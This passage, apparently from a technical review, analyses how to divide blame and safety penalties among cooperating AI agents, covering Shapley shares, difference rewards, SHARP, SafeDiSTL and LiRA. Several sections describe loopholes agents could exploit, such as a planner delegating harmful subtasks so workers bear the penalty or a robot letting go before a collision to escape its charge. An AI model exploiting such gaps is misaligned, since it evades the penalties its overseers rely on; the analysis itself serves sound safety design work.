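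People seem to follow similar reasoning even when nobody fines them. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered participants money for agreeing to the killing of mice. Some participants decided individually about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if at least one member agreed. Significantly more participants agreed in the groups. A group member is pivotal, meaning their choice decides the outcome, only if the other seven all refuse. If each refuses 80% of the time, that happens 21% of the time.

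Falk and colleagues found that beliefs about being pivotal were a main cause of the difference. The effect also appeared in a second experiment, which involved charity instead of mice, and it grew when participants repeated the task. These participants were weighing money against their own scruples, so the result is more relevant to agents that reason about consequences than to agents that learn from scores. A language model that is trying to avoid harm could still justify a violation on the grounds that the harm would happen anyway.

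Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define responsibility so that it does not vanish in such cases. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the agent's act. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

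Multiplying the harm by each agent's degree of responsibility gives a charge of 5 per agent in the overdetermined case and 10 in the joint case. With two agents, this combines the better result of each rule. It removes the bad equilibrium when the gain is 4 and deters the second agent from the joint harm when the gain is 6. The charges for the joint harm total 20, which a training procedure can impose even though a court could not collect it. Each agent's charge for an overdetermined harm still falls to 10/n when n agents act. Chockler and Halpern's definition also concerns whether an outcome happened, so a designer would have to adapt it to harms of different sizes.

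### When the less harmful act costs more

Shapley shares can also reverse the harm ordering. For example, a teammate might switch off a database's backups, which does no harm by itself. An agent could then commit one of two violations. Act m, a careless edit to the database, does a harm of 1 when the backups are on, because someone can restore the data, and 6 when they are off. Act M, taking the database offline without permission, does a harm of 4 when the backups are on and 5 when they are off.

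Since the backups are off, M is the less harmful act. The difference reward charges the agent 5 for M and 6 for m. For two agents, however, the Shapley share is the average of the harm that the act would do alone and the harm that it adds to the teammate's act:

m: (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5
M: (4 + 5)/2 = 4.5.

The agent pays 1 point more for the less harmful act. If the private gains are equal, it will choose m.

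The reversal happens because the Shapley calculation includes a situation that didn't occur, in which the backups were on. The ordering proof for the difference reward relied on subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the agent's act, but the Shapley share adds the harm the act would have done alone, which does. If the teammate switches the backups off with probability q, the expected harm is 1 + 5q for m and 4 + q for M, so M is less harmful once q exceeds 75%. The expected Shapley charge is 1 + 2.5q for m and 4 + 0.5q for M, so the charge is lower for m at every value of q.

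Other rules that penalise redundant harm face the same conflict. Suppose a teammate has already caused a harm of 10, and an agent can either repeat that harm, adding nothing, or cause a separate harm of 1. Repeating the harm leaves the total at 10 instead of 11, so the harm ordering requires repetition to score higher. Shapley shares give a penalty of 5 for the repetition and 1 for the separate harm, reversing the required order. A rule that penalises separate harms at their true size can preserve the ordering here only if its penalty for repetition is less than 1, which is too little to deter agents from causing harm together.

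A designer therefore has to decide which failure is more dangerous. Copies of one model are likely to commit the same violation at the same time, so the stable outcome in which several agents offend is a serious risk. In a team of specialists with different tools, overdetermined harm may be rarer, and it may matter more whether an agent chooses a more or less harmful violation.

### What a division of blame has to give up

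Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) studied this conflict more generally in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They ask how to divide blame among agents for the gap between the best expected score a team could achieve and the score its actual policies achieve. For any group of agents, they also calculate how much of that gap the group could have closed by changing its members' policies while everyone else's stayed the same.

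They define several properties that a method of dividing blame might have:

- Validity means that the total blame never exceeds the loss, and efficiency that it equals the loss.
- Rationality means that no group receives more blame than the loss it could have avoided.
- Symmetry means that agents with identical effects receive equal blame, and invariance that an agent with no effect in any group receives none.
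- Contribution monotonicity means that an agent's blame depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they rise.
- Performance monotonicity means that an agent never receives more blame for switching to a policy that gives the team an equal or better score, while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

Performance monotonicity is similar to the harm ordering but weaker, because a method that blames nobody satisfies it. The harm ordering requires the less harmful act to score strictly higher after counting the agent's private gain.

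The Shapley share satisfies validity, efficiency, symmetry, invariance and contribution monotonicity. It fails rationality in the overdetermined case, because each agent receives a blame of 5 even though neither could have avoided any loss alone. This failure is useful for deterrence, since rationality would require charging each agent zero, which lets both offend. The Shapley share also fails performance monotonicity, as the acts m and M show.

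The Banzhaf index is a similar average that gives every possible group of teammates the same weight, whereas the Shapley share gives every group size the same total weight. The two are identical for two agents, so the Banzhaf index fails on the same examples. In larger teams, its shares can also add up to more or less than the loss.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. For example, suppose an agent can either join its teammate in causing a harm of 10 that requires both of them, or cause a harm of 8 to which the teammate contributes nothing. If the agent joins the teammate, either could have prevented the harm, so symmetry and efficiency give each a blame of 5. If it causes the harm of 8, invariance gives the teammate no blame and efficiency gives the agent all 8. The agent therefore receives more blame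 for the less harmful act, which performance monotonicity forbids.

A court that can't collect more than the damage must accept this result, but a training procedure can avoid it by giving up efficiency. Marginal contribution, one of the methods in the study, does this by assigning each agent blame for the loss it could have avoided alone. This is a difference reward whose default is the agent's best available policy, given what its teammates do. Since that default doesn't depend on the agent's own policy, the method satisfies performance monotonicity.

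Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. It takes the loss that each possible group could have avoided, divides it equally among the group's pivotal members and averages over all groups. An agent is pivotal if it could reduce the loss of at least one group. The method never assigns more total blame than the loss, and it ranks m and M correctly, assigning 3 to m and 2.5 to M.

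Average participation leaves part of the total blame unassigned, and it guarantees performance monotonicity only between policies that leave the same agents pivotal. In the two-agent example, an agent receives a blame of 5 for joining in the harm of 10 but 5.33 for causing the harm of 8, because its teammate is pivotal only in the harm of 10. Average participation also weakens deterrence. When all n agents are pivotal, an agent that lowers the team's score by 1 point receives only 1/n of a point more blame, as it would under an equal split.

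### Blame in simulated teams

To test performance monotonicity, Triantafyllou and colleagues had two agents control one figure on a grid with penalized and dangerous cells. One agent chose the moves but sometimes misjudged the hazards. The other could override a move by taking a penalty, and it used a model of its teammate to learn when to do so. The researchers varied the model's accuracy. The second agent served the team best when the model was correct, and its blame was also lowest then under both marginal contribution and average participation. Under the Shapley share and the Banzhaf index, its blame was lower when it acted on an incorrect model than when the model was correct.

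This happens for the same reason as the reversal of m and M. A policy that compensates well for a flawed teammate may work poorly with an ideal one, and the Shapley share counts both situations. An agent could therefore receive more blame because it guards well against a teammate's mistakes.

A second experiment extends the two hard cases to a team of four. Every agent chooses wrongly, and the team would have avoided the loss only if enough of them had chosen correctly. When one correct agent is enough, the loss requires all four mistakes and is a joint harm. When all four must be correct, any one mistake is enough to cause the whole loss, so the harm is overdetermined. The definitions imply the following total blame, as a percentage of the loss.

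| Correct agents needed | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Shapley share | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 150% | 100% | 73% |
| 3 | 0% | 150% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 7% |

Marginal contribution assigns no blame when at least two agents would have had to act correctly to avoid the loss, because no agent could have avoided it alone. Average participation still assigns some blame, but very little when all four agents would have had to change their actions. Using average participation as a penalty would deter overdetermined harm only slightly more than a difference reward would.

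Triantafyllou and colleagues also considered an investigator who knows the agents' policies only approximately, for example from records of their behaviour. They proposed a further requirement that this uncertainty must never increase an agent's blame. They called it Blackstone consistency, after William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. In their simulations, Shapley shares calculated from an estimated policy typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A version that used the plausible policy most favourable to each agent avoided this but assigned less blame in total. Marginal contribution assigned no blame, even when the errors in the estimated policies were fairly small.

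That caution makes sense for an inquiry after the event, but it also means that a trained agent is not deterred when uncertainty spares it blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues did not measure the effect on behaviour, because they evaluated fixed policies rather than training agents on the blame. They conclude that no method is best for every purpose.

### The default decides what a Shapley share does

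Calculating exact Shapley shares requires a score for every possible group of agents, which means more than a million scores for a team of twenty. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this number by sampling groups. They measure a group's contribution by replacing its members' actions with a default and using a learned critic to predict how much the team's score would change. Their method outperformed earlier ones on the video game StarCraft II, but the wildfire experiments are a reason to distrust a critic's predictions about rare harms.

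A different choice of default can remove both the dilution and the reversal. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) use Shapley shares to divide one agent's result among its successive actions. In training, they replace an action with a new one drawn from the agent's current policy, rather than with a fixed action such as doing nothing. They prove that dividing the reward this way leaves the best policy unchanged. A single learner receives all the shares, so making them add up to the result causes no dilution.

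In a team, each share goes to a different agent, but the same default still helps if the agents choose once and simultaneously. Replacing a teammate's action with another draw from its current policy leaves the average result the same. Every marginal contribution in agent i's Shapley share therefore has the expected value

E[G | aᵢ] − E[G],

where G is the team score and aᵢ is the agent's act. The second term doesn't depend on the act, so the expected shares rank acts as the team score does, with gaps of the same size. If the teammate always switches off the backups, the replacement also switches them off, and m costs the agent 1 point more than M.

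Using the current policy as the default also brings back the zero charge. If both agents always act in the overdetermined case, resampling the teammate's action from that policy gives the same action. An agent's expected share is then the same whether it acts or refrains, so Shapley shares no longer deter agents from offending together. With a fixed harmless default, the shares do penalise redundant harm, but they can reverse the ordering that the current-policy default preserves.

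### SHARP and the credit of planners

Developers have begun to use these ideas to train teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training a team in which a planner divides a question into subtasks, and workers use tools to research them. One model plays every role. Each agent's reward combines a shared score for the correctness of the final answer, a score for valid tool calls, and an individual credit.

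SHARP credits each worker with the score of the team's answer minus the score after masking that worker's contribution. This is a difference reward. Although SHARP is named after Shapley, it doesn't average over groups of workers. If two workers supply the same false fact, and either copy alone would have spoiled the answer, both receive zero credit. Masking also leaves the other agents and their interactions in place, so if their messages already repeat a false fact, masking the contribution of the worker that introduced it may not change the answer.

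The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with every negative credit counted as zero. An answer is either right or wrong, so in a failed attempt no worker can have a positive credit and the planner's credit is always zero, whether the planner assigned a subtask that ruined the answer or the question was too hard. The planner still loses the shared reward for a wrong answer. But if a designer added penalties for harm only to the individual credits, a planner could delegate harmful subtasks and the workers would receive the penalties.

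SHARP averaged 32.56 points on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, a similar method that uses only shared rewards. On one of the benchmarks, MuSiQue, the score was 47.00 without individual credits, 47.60 with credits for the planner alone, 48.00 with credits for the workers alone and 50.76 with both. More precise credit for one agent seems to have helped more when the other's credit was precise too.

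The share of worker calls with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. *Who Deserves the Reward?* describes these calls as harmful, but they harmed only the accuracy of the answer. About 83% of calls received zero credit even after training, which the paper takes as a sign that much of the teams' tool use could be redundant or neutral. The effects of some of those calls may instead have been overdetermined, because another call provided the same useful or damaging information. A difference reward can't distinguish these calls from ones that had no influence.

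### Dividing success and locating failure

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (November 2025) propose treating successes and failures separately. They divide a successful team's score into Shapley shares. To find out what a smaller group would have achieved, they replay the conversation up to the removed agent's first turn and have the remaining agents write new messages. An agent that lowered the score can receive a negative share. A judge then distributes each agent's share among its messages.

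If two agents could each have produced the whole result, Shapley shares give each of them half. This scheme would therefore reward redundant work as well as penalise redundant harm. Yang and colleagues argue that duplicating a teammate's work earns almost nothing under the scheme, but that is true of a difference reward, not of Shapley shares.

A failed attempt scores zero, so there is nothing to divide. Yang and colleagues instead propose finding the first error in the conversation, penalising harmful steps and rewarding later attempts to repair the damage. Rewarding repairs is sensible, because treating everything after the first error as wrong would also penalise the agents that tried to fix it. But the first error isn't always the main cause. For example, one agent may make the first mistake by switching off the backups, which does no harm until another agent makes a careless edit. When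 two agents make independent errors that would each have caused the failure on its own, the order of the errors doesn't show how much responsibility either agent should bear. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments for later work.

### When a language model assigns the credit

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, ask a language model to judge each agent's contribution instead of running counterfactuals. The language model compares pairs of situations from one agent's point of view. Training then fits a scoring function to these judgments and rewards the agent when its action moves the team to a higher-scoring situation. In simple grid games and a task in which five pistons push a ball, agents usually learned faster from these rewards than from a sparse team reward. With only one judgment per pair, however, rewards based on the smallest language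 model (8 billion parameters) did not produce a useful policy in one of the grid games.

In one of the games, an agent heals victims and a teammate clears rubble from their path. In a sample episode, the judge penalized the healing agent at two steps where it did "nothing special" while its teammate made significant progress. Lin and colleagues suggest that the judge was pushing the agent to make progress, which could discourage laziness. But the penalty had little to do with the agent's effect on the team. An agent that regularly scores lower when its teammate succeeds also has a reason to get in the teammate's way.

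In another game, Lin and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team, so that agents don't hesitate or cover for a lazy partner. If the same assumption were applied to harm, the judge would consider what an act would do if the teammate behaved well. An accurate judge would then assess the overdetermined harm at its full 10 points and the joint harm at zero, the opposite of the penalties under the difference reward when both agents offend. It would also prefer the careless edit to taking the database offline, even when the teammate had in fact switched off the backups.

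## Dividing a shared safety cost among agents during training

In the methods described so far, the designer chooses the size of each penalty in advance. In constrained training, the designer instead sets a limit on a shared cost, a single measure of the team's safety violations that is separate from the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the penalty to keep the team within that limit. The designer still has to decide how to divide the penalty among the agents. Of two methods from October 2026, SafeDiSTL penalizes the agents whose actions most influenced the violation, while LiRA divides the penalty in whatever way most increases the agents' total reward.

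### A price that rises when the team exceeds its budget

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard approach. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost C is at most a budget d. To do this, the procedure subtracts λ points of reward for each unit of cost and keeps updating λ, which it calls the multiplier:

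λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − d)).

The multiplier sets the weight of the penalty for violations. It rises while the cost is over budget and falls while the cost is under budget, and β controls how quickly it changes. If β is 0.01 and the budget is 10, a cost of 30 raises the multiplier by 0.2.

If the penalty weight adjusts during training, the designer doesn't have to guess how heavy it must be. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) points out that a penalty inside the reward can conflict with other rewards, so that even the best policy may be unsafe. An adjustable weight, or multiplier, also has difficulties. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports runs in which the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier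 that reacts too slowly lets violations continue, and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly cautious.

An adjustable price can correct a diluted penalty. In the running example, the minor violation gains an agent 2 and causes 5 in harm, while the major violation gains it 4 and causes 20. If an agent is charged for all of its harm, the major violation is its best act at prices below 0.13, the minor violation is best between 0.13 and 0.4, and complying is best above 0.4. If ten agents split every charge, those thresholds rise to 1.33 and 4, so at a price of 1 each agent prefers the major violation. But if this puts the team over budget, the price keeps rising until it offsets the division by ten. A cap on the price can prevent this correction. With a cap of 2, each of the ten agents would still do best by committing the minor violation. And no price can deter an agent whose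 act doesn't change the cost, as in the overdetermined case.

The multiplier also doesn't determine which agents are penalized. *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early treatment of cooperating agents, uses constraints common to all of them. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, assume that each agent already has its own cost functions and limits. They also observe that acts which are safe individually can be dangerous together, as when two cars enter an unprotected junction unaware of each other. Such a danger is hard to divide into separate costs, and Kushwaha and colleagues list assigning blame for violations as an open research problem. The usual solution, full broadcast, is to subtract the same λC from every agent's score.

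### Charging agents for their influence

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) illustrate the problem in *SafeDiSTL* with three robots pushing a large payload past an obstacle towards a goal on the right. To get past, one robot should push upwards while the other two keep pushing right. Zheng and colleagues argue that blaming all three equally produces conflicting corrections, so the payload stops moving.

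Their method begins with a rule about the whole episode, such as "the payload never touches an obstacle". The designer writes it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that hold over time. The rule gives a margin at each moment, which is positive if the payload is clear of the obstacle and negative if they overlap. The episode's cost is its worst violation. The procedure builds up this cost during the episode by adding only the amount by which a violation exceeds the earlier peak:

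Δc = max(0, current violation − highest earlier violation).

Overlaps of 3, 1, 3 and 5 centimetres therefore add costs of 3, 0, 0 and 2, for a total of 5.

The procedure then measures each agent's influence. Using a simulator whose equations it can differentiate, it calculates how much a small change in one agent's action would have changed the episode's margin, with all the other recorded actions held fixed. The size of this effect, z, is the agent's sensitivity at that moment, and it includes delayed effects. With N agents, agent i's charge is

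N · Δc · zᵢ/(z₁ + … + z_N).

If three robots have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1 when the violation grows by 2 centimetres, their charges are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.6. The average is 2, the same charge each robot would receive under full broadcast. The procedure multiplies these charges by λ, but it updates λ from the team's actual cost, so dividing the charge doesn't change the budget. A violation that involves only one robot, such as driving into an obstacle, can have a separate budget and multiplier, so that a robot with a small share of the payload's cost is still penalized for its own violations.

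In theory, robots that receive equal penalties can still learn different corrections. Under full broadcast, a robot that pushes upwards and prevents a collision raises its own expected score, whatever penalties the other robots receive. If equal penalties produce deadlock, the cause must be that the robots learn too slowly from a noisy signal, or that they settle into a pattern that none of them can improve by changing alone.

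### Results with and without equal shares

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three tasks, with six training runs for each. In the transport task, three robots push a package past one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, four agents pass through narrow openings without losing communication. In the traffic task, six regions control how many vehicles enter a shared centre that must not become too full. A safe success means reaching the goal without any violation. MAPPO is a standard method without a safety constraint, and MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian are the constrained methods that Gu and colleagues introduced. The "equal shares" column shows a version of SafeDiSTL that measures cost in the same way but divides it equally among the agents.

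| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal shares | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle: safe successes | 8.8% | 0% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| Transport, two obstacles: safe successes | 2.5% | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Transport, three obstacles: safe successes | 1.0% | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 3.5% |
| Navigation: safe successes | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 2.6% | 43.9% |
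| Traffic: completed trips, relative to MAPPO | 100% | 47.6% | 42.5% | 78.6% | 71.4% |

In transport, SafeDiSTL's safe-success rate was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian, the better of the two constrained baselines. In navigation, its advantage was 11.1 percentage points. In traffic, it completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

The comparison with equal shares is the best test of dividing the safety cost by influence, because the baselines also differ from SafeDiSTL in other ways. In the transport task with one obstacle, the team with equal shares kept the package clear in 74% of episodes but delivered it in only 0.5%, which is consistent with a deadlock. Updating the penalty weight differently raised the equal-shares team's safe-success rate to 5.6%, still far below SafeDiSTL's 35.6%.

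In traffic, the team with equal shares completed more trips than SafeDiSTL, and both kept the time above the centre's limit to 0.5% or less of MAPPO's. SafeDiSTL's advantage over the baselines in that task must therefore come from something other than how it divides the cost, perhaps from how it measures it. The navigation results are hard to interpret because MAPPO-Lagrangian, which also assigns every agent the same cost, did 30 points better than the equal-shares version of SafeDiSTL. In that task, the details of training evidently matter at least as much as how the cost is divided.

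A training method can also produce more safe successes while causing more harm. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL kept the package clear of them in 17.4% of episodes, compared with 21.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. The team with equal shares kept it clear in 62.2% but never delivered it.

### How an agent can shed its share

SafeDiSTL measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, a limitation Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two equally strong robots hold a payload, and one pushes it towards an obstacle while the other pushes it away. A small change in either robot's force would move the payload equally far, so their sensitivities are equal and SafeDiSTL gives them the same penalty for a collision.

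An agent is deterred by the difference between its penalties for different acts, so penalizing the robot that steers away can still give it the right incentive. If the robot's share is one half whatever it does, pushing away harder reduces the overlap and therefore its own penalty. But the robot's share can depend on its act. Suppose that by pushing away it limits the overlap to 2 centimetres, and each robot receives a penalty of 2. If it lets go instead, the overlap is 5 centimetres, but because it no longer influences the payload, it receives no penalty and its partner receives a penalty of 10. The robot's penalty is then lower for the more harmful act.

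The procedure treats the shares as constants when it calculates an update, but it still reinforces actions that lead to low charges, so a robot could learn to let go of the payload. The shares also depend on the agents' influence at the moment the violation grows, so a robot that aims the payload at an obstacle and lets go before the collision can escape the charge. A difference reward would avoid this but needs extra simulations. Zheng and colleagues suggest extra simulations for cases where a simulator's equations can't be differentiated, and a designer who can run them could calculate difference rewards instead.

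Measuring only new peaks also leaves some violations unpenalised. After an overlap of 5 centimetres, later overlaps of 2 and 4 centimetres both add nothing to the cost, so the cost doesn't discourage an agent from choosing the larger one. The capped team score has the same defect. Adding the violation to the cost at every step would remove it, but when Zheng and colleagues trained transport teams that way, with the cost split equally among the agents, the teams never delivered the package.

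### Learning shares that raise total reward

*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) begins with two delivery robots approaching a narrow corridor. One carries an urgent package and the other is on its way to collect one. Either can prevent a collision by waiting, but a delay matters more for the loaded robot. The paper's method, LiRA, is meant to learn which robot should give way.

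Each agent has its own reward, rᵢ, and all the agents share one cost, c. LiRA gives agent i a responsibility share ρᵢ, and the shares of all N agents add up to 1. The agent trains on

rᵢ − Nλρᵢc.

With equal shares, Nρᵢ is 1 and every agent receives the full penalty λc. An agent with half the average share receives half that penalty. As in SafeDiSTL, the multiplier depends only on the total cost.

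To choose the shares, LiRA repeatedly pauses training and makes several copies of the agents. It trains the copies briefly under the current shares and measures their welfare, which is the sum of their rewards before any charge for the safety cost. It then estimates which change in the shares would raise welfare. This estimate accounts for how new shares would change the agents' behaviour and therefore the data they learn from. Finally, LiRA discards the copies, adjusts the shares and resumes training.

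Cao and colleagues prove that, in games that meet certain conditions, changing the shares can raise or lower welfare while leaving every binding cost at its budget. The multiplier adjusts to keep the total the same, but the agents divide the work of avoiding harm differently. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so the theorem gives a reason to try the method with them but doesn't guarantee that it works.

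In simple cases, equal shares lead the right agents to give way. When every agent faces the same penalty per unit of harm, λ, each avoids harm up to the point where avoiding one more unit would lose it λ points of reward, so no agent could take over some of this work from another and lose less reward doing it. In one of Cao and colleagues' worked examples, equal shares are indeed best if every agent's reward counts equally. Unequal shares can help when the designer cares more about some agents' rewards, or when one agent's acts affect another's reward. They might also help agents that haven't finished learning, or that need to settle which of them should yield.

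### LiRA's results in four tasks

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. In CityLearn, the goal is to keep the occupants of three buildings comfortable without exceeding a limit on the buildings' combined electricity use. In MABIM, 400 agents manage stocks of different products, with limits on rejected orders at two links in the supply network. In Harvest, seven agents collect a common resource. In MetaDrive, four cars share a limit on safety events. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs, or six for MetaDrive.

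| Task and measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn: welfare (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
| CityLearn: electricity above the limit (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| MABIM: welfare (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| MABIM: first rejection cost (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
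| MABIM: second rejection cost (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| Harvest: welfare | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
| Harvest: shared cost | 68.00 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| MetaDrive: welfare | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| MetaDrive: safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

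LiRA had the highest average welfare in every task, but the evidence is weak. Its largest relative gain, 29% over equal shares, was in MetaDrive, where the difference of 14.5 points is smaller than either method's standard deviation. LiRA was also the only method whose average stayed within the MetaDrive budget. In MABIM, all three methods exceeded the first budget. In CityLearn, LiRA's average cost was just under budget, but its standard deviation of 7.48 over three runs implies that at least one run exceeded the budget by more than 4 kWh. By the same reasoning, at least one equal-shares run exceeded it by more than 3 kWh.

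The Harvest result is puzzling because every method's average cost was far below the budget. If the cost stays below budget, the multiplier falls to zero, leaving no penalty for the shares to divide. LiRA's higher welfare in Harvest may reflect an earlier stage of training when the multiplier was positive, or it may be due to chance.

In CityLearn, separate multipliers gave exactly the same result as equal shares. Cao and colleagues started the three multipliers at the same value and updated each from the same total cost and budget, so the three stayed equal. Separate multipliers can differ when each agent has its own measured cost, but without such measurements they give no information about which agents should bear the penalty. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a study of mobile networks, each base station has a multiplier for its own energy budget, and each user has one for a budget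 of switches between stations.

In one CityLearn run that Cao and colleagues examined in detail, LiRA assigned the three buildings shares of 39.5%, 38.7% and 21.8%. Under equal shares, the first two buildings were too cold for 314 and 232 of the 719 steps, and the third was too warm for 318. Compared with equal shares, LiRA reduced electricity use in all three buildings. It raised the first building's comfort reward by 4,430 and the second's by 480, and lowered the third's by 30.

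This is a weak test of dividing a real burden, because the first two buildings were cooling more than was good for their own comfort. A higher price on electricity pushed them to cool less, which would have raised their own rewards even if electricity had been free. They had probably not finished learning, since each run used only 300 batches of 12 steps, about five times the length of the evaluation.

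The CityLearn result also depends on LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six nearby settings on the same three training seeds, varying how far ahead LiRA looked, how many copies it made and how quickly it changed the shares. Three of the six gave lower welfare than equal shares, and all six exceeded the budget on average.

### Influence or cheapest avoidance

The two principles can put the charge on different agents. Suppose two delivery robots will collide, at a cost of 10, unless one yields. The loaded robot loses 6 points by yielding, and the empty robot loses 2. The loaded robot is faster and has four times as much influence on the collision. The table shows how high the price must be before each robot would rather yield than collide.

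| Division of the charge (loaded, empty) | Loaded robot yields above | Empty robot yields above |
|---|---|---|
| By influence: 80%, 20% | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Equal: 50%, 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| By cheapest avoidance: 20%, 80% | 1.5 | 0.125 |

As the penalty weight rises from zero, dividing the penalty by influence makes the loaded robot yield first, which loses 6 points to avoid a collision that the empty robot could have avoided by losing 2. Dividing the penalty equally makes the empty robot yield first, but at a weight of 1, each robot has a reason to yield unless the other does, so both may wait. Assigning the penalty to the robot that loses least by yielding prevents this, because at that weight only the empty robot has a reason to yield.

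Penalising agents according to their influence resembles strict liability. Influence is usually easier to measure than the cost of avoidance, which LiRA has to discover by trial. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) instead estimates responsibility from observed behaviour, defining it as an agent's willingness to depart from what it would otherwise do to keep an interaction safe. By this definition, a driver who swerves to avoid a collision takes on more responsibility, but a penalty based on influence could punish the same driver for having a large effect.

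Neither principle guarantees the harm ordering. SafeDiSTL can reverse it because an agent's share can fall when its act becomes more harmful. LiRA avoids that reversal because an agent's share doesn't depend on its latest act, so a more harmful act always has a higher charge while the price and the share are above zero. But the extra charge must also outweigh the extra private gain. With h for harm and g for private gain, this requires

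Nλρᵢ(h_H − h_L) > g_H − g_L.

An agent with a small share can fail this test. In the running example, with a team of ten and a price of 0.5, complying is the best choice under equal shares. But an agent with a share of only 2% faces a price of 0.1. It scores 1.5 for the minor violation and 2 for the major one, so it commits the major violation. If the budget is 20, the team can still meet it because the other nine agents comply. LiRA's optional minimum share can limit this problem.

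LiRA also counts an agent's gain from harm as part of welfare, so the more an agent gains from a violation, the stronger the case for giving it a small share of the safety cost. That may be reasonable for buildings that need electricity, but Stigler objected to counting an arsonist's gain, and his objection applies when the designer wants to stop the harmful act altogether.

### Harm below the budget

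A budget permits harm up to its limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that, at the best solution, a constraint that the policy satisfies with room to spare has a multiplier of zero. Similarly, when an update breaks one of an agent's limits in Du and colleagues' method, the repair step gives zero weight to any cost already within its own limit.

The next table applies this to one agent in the running example. It shows the penalty weight training would settle on if the agent received the full penalty for its own harm, and what the agent would then do.

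| Budget for average harm | Price | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0.4 | Complies |
| 3 | 0.4 | Complies 40% of the time, commits the minor violation 60% |
| 10 | 0.13 | Commits the minor violation two-thirds of the time, the major one a third |
| 20 or more | 0 | Always commits the major violation |

With a budget of 10, the two violations have exactly the same score at the penalty weight where training settles. Otherwise the agent would always choose the higher-scoring one, and its average harm would be 5 or 20. The harm ordering therefore fails because the scores are tied. With a budget of 20 or more, the major violation scores higher because no penalty remains to offset its larger gain.

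Because the budget limits average harm, it also permits rare but severe harm. An average of 3 could come from a 20-point harm in 15% of episodes and none in the rest. The agent in this example wouldn't choose that pattern, because minor violations bring more gain per point of harm, but it would if the major violation were profitable enough.

A budget of zero removes the allowance. *ReLOAD* (2023) explains that the multiplier can then only rise, so the constraint comes to dominate the task reward. The team may give up useful work that carries a slight risk. A minimum penalty is less drastic. In this example, any minimum above 0.4 would make complying the best choice even when the team was well within its budget, and the multiplier could still raise the penalty if the cost exceeded the limit. The minimum would have to be higher for an agent that received only part of the penalty. To set it,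 the designer would again have to estimate what agents gain from harm, which constrained training was supposed to make unnecessary.

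## Whether teammates will report one another's harmful acts

A supervisor who can't see what each agent did can't penalize each agent for its own harm. Teammates often see more than the supervisor does, and the main argument for group penalties is that they give teammates a reason to stop or report the harmful acts they see. But in a team that trains on a shared reward, stopping a harmful act may also stop work that earns reward for every member.

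### What members know

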